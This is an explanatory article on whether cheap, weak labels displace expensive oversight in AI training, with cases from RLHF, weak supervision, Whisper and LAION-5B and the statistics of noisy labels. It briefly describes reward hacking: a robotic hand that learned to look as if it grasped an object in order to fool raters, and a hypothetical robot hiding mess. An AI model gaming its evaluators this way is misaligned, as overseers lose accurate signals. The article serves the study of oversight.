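# When cheaper but weaker oversight displaces stronger, expensive oversight in AI training

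## What is the claim that cheap oversight displaces expensive oversight?

In machine learning, oversight means judging an AI system's outputs to train or check the system. People or programs can do the judging, and each judgement is called a label, which can be a class, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Developers can get a small number of expensive labels from experts who have time to check the work, or many cheap labels from crowd workers, simple rules, other AI models and automatic tests. The displacement claim is that cheap labels tend to replace expensive ones even where the cheap labels are worse.

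No single author has made the whole argument. Its parts come from technical papers on training, a textbook, a book chapter on AI and competition, and essays by safety researchers. Most of these sources address narrower questions, so each premise needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### From a judgement to a changed model

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France continues with more questions about Germany and Italy.

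The usual way of turning such a model into an assistant follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors next ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores outputs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labelled anything in that stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the outputs of a model trained this way to those of the original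 GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Training relies mostly on rankings because they are easier to obtain than ideal answers written by people. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and had raters compare the summaries. In one post, a vet assistant complained that almost no flea treatment worked any longer. Only a product called Comfortis had helped, and the writer worried about reports of severe reactions in other dogs. Summary A included Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist, which is the reverse of what the post reported.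 Summary B said that nothing had worked, which is also wrong, and that Comfortis was not a long-term solution, which is closer to the writer's worry. Raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale.

Suppose the rater prefers B. The reward model gives each summary a number, r(A) and r(B), and training tries to reduce the quantity

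loss = −log σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The value of σ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores A one point above B, that probability is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If it scores B one point above A, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore raises B's score relative to A's. Because the same parameters score every summary, it also raises the scores of other summaries that share B's features, whatever those features are.

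The summarising model then practises on other posts. For a post x and a summary y, its reward is

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets how heavily to penalise drift away from that starting point. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons and ran the reinforcement learning for one million episodes, each a single scored summary. One human judgement thus stood behind roughly fifteen scored summaries, and a rater's carelessness about Comfortis could affect posts that have nothing to do with fleas.

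### Who or what supplies the labels

Besides paid raters, developers use AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare outputs, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). For some tasks they use a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes by running a test or matching a final answer.

| Source of labels | Good at | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with time to check | Hard technical work, disputed cases, reference answers | Few labels, slow delivery |
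| Trained contractor | Comparing ordinary outputs under detailed instructions | Haste, uneven skill |
| Crowd worker | Simple judgements in volume | Little training or context |
| Product user | Real requests, at almost no cost | Unrepresentative or malicious votes |
| Heuristic or database | Regular patterns across very large datasets | The same mistake wherever the rule misfires |
| AI judge | Consistent grading of open-ended text | Systematic leanings, such as favouring its own answers |
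| Automatic test | Code, mathematics, exact instructions | No information about anything outside the test |

Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than one cent.

However, price is a poor guide to accuracy. Oversight is strong if its judgements accurately reflect what people actually want, and weak if they are less accurate, whatever it costs. A unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one, costs almost nothing and can catch a fault that a hurried engineer would miss, but it won't reveal a security hole that its author did not think of. Expensive raters make mistakes too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of the method's weaknesses, cites an experiment by Saunders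 and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

The type of label error also matters. Averaging several labels reduces noise, which is random error, but not bias, which is error that consistently goes in the same direction.

The ratings in the Reddit project were quite noisy. Raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on one subset of comparisons, and taking the majority view of three raters raised this to 77%. As an example of bias, the review describes a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer so that it only looked like it was grasping. More raters would have made the same mistake, because they would have seen the same images.

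Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. The rule probably holds best for everyday tasks. According to the review, human feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate will probably be biased too, in unknown ways.

### The cost problem of 2016

The conflict between cost and accuracy entered the AI safety literature as "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, explained the term with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The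 robot can do well on both checks by sweeping the mess under the rug.

The agenda described this as a problem of using a "limited oversight budget" efficiently. In its main proposal, the robot receives the detailed human evaluation on only a small fraction of its attempts and learns which cheap signals predict that evaluation, and under what conditions. As a first experiment, the agenda suggested giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts in a simple control task and seeing whether learning stayed nearly as fast. Another proposal, distant supervision, included asking users for rules that each generate many weak labels. Cheap labels were thus part of the remedy from the start, though the main proposal kept some strong oversight to learn when to trust them.

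Later writers began using the term for a different problem, in which people might be unable to judge an output however much was spent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 agenda with asking how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed those of their evaluators. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) assumes that the correct judgement is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) and the essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* return to the original meaning. The displacement claim is mainly about the original problem, because it concerns judgements that people could make well if someone paid for their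 time.

### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training consumes many labels.
2. Developers have a fixed budget for labels.
3. Developers measure gains by standards that cheap labels already satisfy.
4. Competitors punish delay.
5. Pipelines built on cheap labels are hard to reverse.

The claim assumes that training needs many labels, which is a statistical premise. In the Reddit project, each doubling of the number of comparisons between 8,000 and 64,000 raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, three more points would take between six and seven times as many labels. These gains make it attractive to collect more labels, but whether a thousand hasty labels are worth more than a hundred careful ones depends on how much of the error in the labels is random noise.

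The fixed budget is an economic premise and the least controversial of the five. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one. Stiennon and colleagues knew that three raters per comparison gave more reliable labels, but usually paid for one so they could label more comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats a trade-off between cost and quality as inherent to human feedback, and predicts that cost pressure will push companies to cut corners, for instance by taking free data from product users. A limited budget forces developers to choose, but they could choose to buy fewer, better labels.

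In this argument, the way models are evaluated tips the choice towards cheap labels. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models mainly by asking their contractors to rate the outputs. The review of RLHF points out that when human approval is the signal for both training and evaluation, failures in one will be correlated with failures in the other. If the raters overlook a kind of error, a developer who pays for stronger oversight during training will see little or no improvement and will reasonably stop paying. Lambert's account of AI feedback fits this pattern. Early studies that judged models solely on chat tasks found that AI labels could completely replace human ones, whereas later work with broader tests found it best to send a set of difficult cases to people.

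The premise about delay is economic. Its best-known source, Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, argues that an AI system able to act without waiting for human decisions would have a speed advantage over more closely supervised competitors, and gives high-frequency trading as an early case. That argument is about systems in operation, so extending it to training requires separate evidence that good labels are slow to obtain. Lambert provides some, reporting that buyers of human labels in mathematics and coding have to book weeks ahead and then receive the data in weekly batches.

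Competition can also favour the more expensive method, as it did with RLHF. A commenter on the essay *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* observed that researchers had published the method in 2017 but that very few leading AI systems used it, because developers preferred simpler forms of human supervision. That is close to the displacement claim, but it did not stay true. According to Lambert, many companies doubted after the release of ChatGPT that they needed RLHF, which takes more data, computing and time than plain fine-tuning. The companies that adopted it early gained an advantage, and the method became standard. A company can lose ground to rivals by releasing a visibly worse product as well as by releasing late, so the premise about delay is strongest where users cannot easily see the loss of quality.

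The claim assumes that institutions find this displacement hard to reverse. This premise comes from *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought that compared judging only an AI system's final result with judging each step of its reasoning. Ought argued that training on results is an "attractor", because a developer can almost always improve a system on any one metric by optimising the whole system for it, after which the parts no longer make sense separately. It added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on results than for training on feedback about reasoning. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a forum version of the essay, says more bluntly that an entrenched architecture is hard to leave, and harder still if it is based on results.

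Supervising results is not always cheap, though. Test results are cheap to collect, but Ought considers the outcome of a thirty-year policy somewhere between expensive and impossible to collect. Ought also expected that people would probably switch to supervising the reasoning in high-stakes uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, as long as someone had developed the know-how in time. Its argument therefore supports the claim that pipelines tend to persist, but leaves open how strongly this applies to cheap labels.

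### Three different conclusions

People who accept some or all of these premises may draw any of three conclusions from them:

- Cheap oversight is more cost-effective, meaning that each dollar buys more measured quality.
- Cheap oversight is more widely adopted.
- Cheap oversight is as safe, meaning that systems trained with it are no more likely to do harm.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A method can spread without being cost-effective. Ought, for example, believed that the large laboratories preferred training on results as a matter of research taste, even where it worked worse. A method can also look cost-effective but fail to displace the more expensive one. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-generated preferences about as good as human ones, but that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

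Safety is the furthest from the premises, none of which is about it. In the cleaning robot example, checking for visible dirt might produce the cleanest-looking offices per dollar, and every manufacturer might use it. Neither fact would show whether the robot damages things while it cleans, which a detailed inspection would penalise and a dirt check ignores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* identified such omissions as the danger of cheap signals. To find them, someone has to look for the damage directly, using a better check than the one that trained the robot.

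## Where has cheap supervision won before in machine learning?

Since 2009, researchers working on text, images and speech have repeatedly replaced careful annotators with cheaper sources of labels, such as heuristics, databases, web metadata or other models. They call this weak supervision. The cheap labels were less accurate but far more numerous, and the resulting models often matched or beat earlier ones on hand-labelled tests.

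### Facts from a database

Relation extraction means finding facts in text, such as who works for a company or which country a city is in. Systems used to learn this from sentences labeled by hand, and a standard collection contained about 17,000 examples. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used the online database Freebase instead. Whenever Freebase listed two names as related, their program treated every sentence containing both as a possible example of that relation.

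The rule was crude. For the fact that Richmond is in Virginia, it might pick out a good example, such as "Richmond, the capital of Virginia". But it might also match the fact that Nantes is in France to a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped French Protestants. To reduce the effect of such poor examples, the classifier combined evidence from all the sentences that mentioned the same pair of names.

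Mintz and colleagues trained their system on 1.8 million facts, over 100 times the number of hand-labelled examples. It extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%, so about one in three was wrong. They tested it against held-back Freebase facts and had crowd workers judge samples of its output.

Later researchers often used only the automatic test, which counts a true fact as an error if it is missing from Freebase, an incomplete database. *Active Testing* (2020) found such cases among the most confident predictions of one system. For another system, it measured a distance of 0.55 between the accuracy curves from the automatic test and from human evaluation. Correcting the test with a few human checks reduced the distance to 0.15, and checking more than about 100 pairs of names brought little further improvement. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) built two hand-labelled test sets and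 found that models relied on shallow clues, such as guessing the relation from the names alone. Cheap labels took over much of the testing as well as the training in relation extraction, and researchers got a distorted picture of their progress.

### Rules written by experts

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) lets experts write labelling rules as short programs. One task was to search medical papers for mentions of chemicals that cause diseases. A simple rule looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, votes "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is absent. Other rules might use a database or an older classifier. Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is, combines the votes into a probability for each example, and trains a model on those probabilities.

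Snorkel can estimate accuracy without any correct answers, because accurate rules tend to agree with each other. Take a simplified case with three rules, A, B and C, that always vote, make independent errors and do better than chance. Suppose A agrees with B 58% of the time, A agrees with C 58% of the time, and B agrees with C 52% of the time. For each pair, let q be twice the agreement rate minus one. The accuracy of A, written a, then follows from

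(2a − 1)² = q(A,B) × q(A,C) / q(B,C) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

which gives a = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and for C.

The method fails if the rules make the same mistakes. If C were a copy of B, the two would always agree, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100% and A's at only 58%. Snorkel tries to detect such correlations and correct for them. But if every rule mislabels the same kind of sentence, someone has to compare the output with correct labels to find the error, because the rules still agree.

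In a user study, experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labels. Across a wider set of tasks, models trained on large hand-labelled sets were still slightly better, but Snorkel came within an average of 3.60% of them. Snorkel also saved most of the work of hand labelling, and its rules could label as much new text as the user had.

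Ratner and colleagues kept a small hand-labelled set for development and another for the final test. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu and colleagues later objected that developers could often do better by training directly on the clean examples they had set aside.

### Images from the web

For most of the 2010s, the standard training set for image recognition was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images whose labels crowd workers had checked. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun et al., 2017) used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had labelled them using signals from the web, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Training on JFT-300M before ImageNet raised accuracy on the ImageNet test from 77.5% to 79.2%. Performance on several tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase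 brought a similar gain.

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook (2018) went further in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, using 3.5 billion Instagram photos with the users' hashtags as labels. The dataset was about 2,700 times the size of ImageNet. Their best model reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Like the Google team, they still used ImageNet's human-checked labels for the last stage of training and for testing.

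CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, skipped the last stage. Its developers collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks, one for images and one for text, to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. To classify a new picture, the system compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Without training on any ImageNet examples, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a well-known network trained on all 1.28 million. The developers still used human-labelled datasets to test CLIP, and they repeatedly consulted these datasets while designing it.

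### Web transcripts for speech

In speech recognition, a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours of carefully transcribed audio, and a project that merged seven existing datasets reached 5,140 hours. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They were partly responding to evidence that gains from careful but narrow datasets may not carry over to other data. In OpenAI's earlier work on images, fine-tuning a model on ImageNet had raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2% without improving its average accuracy on seven other datasets.

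Many of the transcripts came from older speech recognition systems, and translation research had shown that mixing human and machine-made data can significantly harm performance. The team therefore wrote rules to remove machine-made transcripts, which were often entirely in capitals, entirely in lower case, or without commas. Another program checked that the audio and transcript were in the same language. After training a first model, the team sorted the data sources by error rate and size, inspected the worst by hand, and removed more machine-made captions along with incomplete and badly aligned transcripts.

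This filtering limits what we can learn from Whisper about AI feedback. Its success is evidence that cheap labels can work, but people had mostly produced those labels for other purposes, and the developers treated labels from AI systems as contamination. Their rules also relied on machine transcripts looking different from human ones, which is less reliable now that good systems use commas and capitals correctly.

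Later developers did train on AI-made transcripts. Models such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper's own output, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's defects are therefore not confined to Whisper. But the evidence is mixed, as *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper is less prone to inventing text on long recordings than the original.

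To measure Whisper's accuracy, Radford and colleagues used the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript.

"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compared Whisper, which had not been trained on any of the datasets used in the comparison, with wav2vec 2.0, which had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a standard dataset of about 1,000 hours of speech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's main test. On other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On a set of 25 recordings, professional transcribers working without computer assistance had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

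The team also trained a medium-sized model on different amounts of the data.

| Hours of training audio | Error rate, English (%) | Error rate, many languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

More data helped every time, but the last 12.5-fold increase cut the English error rate by only one point. Radford and colleagues thought the model might have needed longer training to benefit from so much data, or might have been close to the limit of what more data could achieve.

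None of these results isolates the effect of label quality. Whisper's audio covered many more speakers, settings and recording conditions than LibriSpeech's, so variety may explain much of its advantage. The team also did not compare it with a model trained on careful transcripts that cost the same. The results show that a huge, varied collection of imperfect transcripts can be better than a small, narrow collection of good ones, but they don't show that cheap labels are the best use of a given budget.

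Some labelling errors persisted at this scale because they were systematic rather than random. Whisper translated Welsh unusually badly despite supposedly having 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data. Most of that data was English audio with English captions, which the language detector had misclassified as Welsh. Early versions of Whisper also produced false speaker names, because many online transcripts include names that can't be inferred from a short clip. The developers removed this error by briefly training on transcripts without such names.

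### Invented passages in transcripts

Radford and colleagues acknowledged that Whisper sometimes produced text with no connection to the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in 13,140 short segments from recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed every segment in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the segments where the two versions differed and were longer than what the speaker had said.

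They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss invented text that was identical in both runs. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a false statement about someone's health, or a link to a website. One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

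Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, would barely register the problem. The segments averaged about 14 words, so ten invented words in each of 1.4% of the segments would raise the rate by about one percentage point. A developer could offset that increase by correcting harmless slips elsewhere.

Whisper also invented text more often for people with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% for the comparison group. Koenecke and colleagues linked the difference to pauses, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Such errors could matter a great deal in medicine. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits.

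It is unclear how much of Whisper's invented text results from cheap labels. Some of it seems to come from video captions in the training data, such as the "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added to a retelling of Cinderella. But Koenecke and colleagues also suspected Whisper's design, which generates text in much the same way as a language model. Five other companies' services invented nothing on 187 audio segments, but the researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which biased the comparison against Whisper. Mei and colleagues tested six services on a broader set of recordings, using transcripts from October 2023, and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of files. Neither study could vary the training data and the design separately.

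OpenAI's service improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The downloadable versions still had trouble with silence and background noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% on a different test set, which the researchers reduced to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Researchers could measure these repairs easily because the correct transcript of a recording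 without speech is empty.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

After CLIP, the non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, an open dataset of the same kind, with links to about 5.8 billion images and their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION used CLIP to discard images that did not match their captions, and ran other filters to remove illegal content.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material for the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel mainly compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images with those of known abuse images. Classifiers and searches for similar images found further candidates, which outside organisations checked. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*,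 the search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset that December. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version after matching the links against more than 16 million hashes, most of them from two child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, many of which were probably already dead. This was about one link in 2.6 million, far too few to affect any average measure of quality. LAION concluded that the best available filters were "not reliable enough" on their own and recommended that other developers use expert lists too. Using the lists, LAION applied careful expert judgements to billions of links with little effort, but cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it.

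### Differences from training AI assistants

These cases are good evidence that developers will adopt cheap labels on a large scale. They are weaker evidence that developers will do so even when cheap labels lead to worse results, because the image and speech models did better on independent tests than models trained only on careful labels. Training AI assistants also differs in ways that make the older successes an uncertain guide.

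The older systems learned from inputs that were fixed before training began, such as Whisper's recordings and Facebook's photos. In RLHF, each update changes the answers the assistant writes, so the reward model may have to score kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the set people labeled.

Label errors in the older cases also did not depend on what the model learned. Instagram users chose wrong hashtags regardless of what Facebook's classifier had learned, so an error affecting 1% of the labels still affected 1% as training went on. By contrast, if a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer, training makes the assistant more likely to produce it, and an initially rare error can become common.

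Finally, most of the older fields had stable tests. Anyone who doubts a transcript can listen to the recording, and researchers could reuse the same hand-labelled images for years. Reference answers are much harder to write for long pieces of research or advice, and developers often evaluate assistants with the same kind of judgement they used in training. Relation extraction is the closest precedent here, because researchers used the same database to label the training data and to score the test.

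The differences are smaller when developers fine-tune an assistant on a fixed collection of answers written by another AI model. Because the collection is fixed, its errors cannot grow in response to the assistant, much as with Distil-Whisper. Even then, models can influence the training data of later models. Koenecke and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, so any passages that Whisper invented could have entered GPT-4's training text.

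## When are many cheap labels worth more than a few good ones?

Whether many cheap labels are worth more than a few good ones depends on how much of their error is noise rather than bias, because averaging reduces only noise. Simple mathematics covers both kinds of error and gives a rough price above which a cheap label is not worth buying.

### Majority voting

Suppose three raters each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary is accurate. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

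q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so three raters who are each right 70% of the time are right 78% of the time as a group. For any odd number n of raters, the formula is

q = Σ C(n, i) × pⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − p)ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = (n − 1)/2,

where i is the number of wrong votes and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which raters cast them.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
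|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When raters are weak, adding more of them improves a majority vote slowly. It takes about 40 raters with 60% accuracy to match one with 90% accuracy. If raters are right less than 50% of the time, voting makes the labels less accurate. For example, the majority vote of three raters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

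A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater alone. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when three raters of unequal skill do better than the best of them. If their accuracies are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right about 78.5% of the time, which beats all three. If they are 50%, 70% and 90%, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the 90% rater alone.

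### Crowd workers against experts

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested how well this works with real people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label five kinds of language data that already had expert labels. The workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events came first, how similar two words were, which meaning of "president" a passage used, and how strongly a headline conveyed certain emotions. The team collected ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82.

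On most tasks, the pooled labels were close to the experts'. For the sentence task, the majority of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. For "president", the workers' majority differed from the expert label on one of 177 passages, where the expert label had wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

The emotion task allowed the most detailed comparison, because six experts had rated the same 100 headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of five experts. A single expert did better than a single worker on every rating, but on average, four workers together matched one expert. A dollar bought 3,500 worker labels, equivalent to at least 875 expert labels.

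The number of workers needed to match a single expert varied a lot between emotions. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, ten workers reached a correlation of 0.689, still short of the expert's 0.711. Judging by how quickly the correlation rose from one worker (0.418) to ten, about fifteen would probably have been enough. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that averaging had stopped working, and better evidence that the value of a cheap label can differ several-fold between very similar questions. A developer can discover these differences only by comparing some of the labels with an expert's.

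Correlation is also a forgiving measure. If every worker had rated fear 20 points too high, the correlation would have been exactly the same.

Snow and colleagues then used the ratings to train a simple program that predicted emotions from the words in a headline. For five of the seven ratings, training on one worker's label per headline worked better than training on one expert's labels. They suggested that everyone, expert or not, has strong personal leanings, which affect every label when one expert rates the whole set but partly cancel when several workers share it. The programs were all poor, however. Even when they were trained on the average of ten workers' labels, their predictions had a mean correlation of only 0.19 with the experts' ratings.

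### The value of one noisy label

Voting uses several labels for each item. A developer could instead buy one label each for many items and let the errors cancel across the dataset.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether people prefer a new assistant to an old one. Each preference for the new assistant scores +1 and each preference for the old one scores −1, and the true average is μ. A hurried rater reports the opposite of the true preference with probability e. The expected score is then

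(1 − e) × μ + e × (−μ) = (1 − 2e)μ.

The errors shrink the result towards zero. If the developer knows e, dividing the average by (1 − 2e) removes the shrinkage, but this also magnifies the random variation. When preferences are close to evenly split, each score has a variance of about 1, so the corrected average of n noisy labels has a variance of

1 / [n(1 − 2e)²],

compared with 1/n for n clean labels. A noisy label is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one.

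For a rater with 80% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.2 and each label is worth 0.36 of a clean label. If it costs a tenth as much, the price of one clean label buys ten noisy ones, which are worth 3.6 clean labels. At 70% accuracy, the same money buys the equivalent of 1.6 clean labels, and at 60% only 0.4. Labels at a tenth of the price break even at an accuracy of about 66%.

Noisy labels lose much more of their value when the event being measured is rare. Suppose 5% of an assistant's outputs are harmful and the rater is wrong 20% of the time in both directions. The rater will flag about 23% of outputs, and more than four in five of those will be harmless. A noisy label is then worth about a tenth as much as a clean one, so paying a tenth of the price saves nothing. Cheap labels are therefore a better buy for measuring which of two assistants people prefer than for measuring how often an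 assistant does something rare and dangerous.

The same discount applies to training a classifier. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction R of items, it disagrees with randomly flipped labels on a fraction

e + (1 − 2e)R.

With e = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 32%, so the better classifier still has fewer disagreements. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that this ordering makes learning possible. With enough labels, a program that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements will still tend to pick a good one.

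Comparing the two classifiers with noisy labels takes more labels because the errors shrink the measured gap from ten points to six. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), which uses an earlier result by Angluin, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate. At 80% accuracy, that is about 2.8 times as many as with error-free labels.

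### Another label or another item?

A developer with a fixed number of noisy labels can label the same items repeatedly or label more items once. For testing, labeling more items is usually better. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Taking the majority of three labels per item makes the expected gap between the classifiers at most 1.5 times as large, while labeling three times as many items once improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. They proved that single labels are best when the total number of labels is large, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and smaller numbers of labels found no exception.

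Sheng and colleagues found that whether training benefits more from relabelling old items or labelling new ones depends on how accurate the raters are and how many items are already labelled. They took 12 datasets with known labels, flipped labels at random to simulate unreliable raters, and trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of tests. On a dataset about mushrooms, with raters who were right 60% of the time and 100 items already labelled once, relabelling those items helped more than labelling new ones, even when new items were free. With 80% accuracy and only 50 items, labelling new items helped more, because 50 mushrooms were too few to learn from even with perfect labels.

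Relabelling is also more attractive when the items themselves are expensive, as with medical scans. When an item cost three times as much as a label and raters were right 60% of the time, taking the majority of five labels per item beat single labelling on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

Developers can gain more by choosing which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues got the best results by adding labels where both the existing votes and the trained classifier were uncertain. This raised average accuracy to 79.5%, versus 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. Relabelling the items with the most divided votes worked badly in the long run, because it kept adding labels to a few disputed items and never returned to those where the first raters had happened to agree on a wrong answer.

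Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, replied that a better training method removes much of the need for relabelling. Their method trains a classifier on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the classifier, and then retrains with more weight on the reliable workers. They showed that, when items cost nothing and workers are equally skilled, one label per item is best once the workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments it was best at much lower accuracies too. A weakness of the method is that a worker who makes the same mistakes as the classifier will look reliable.

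### Learning through heavy noise

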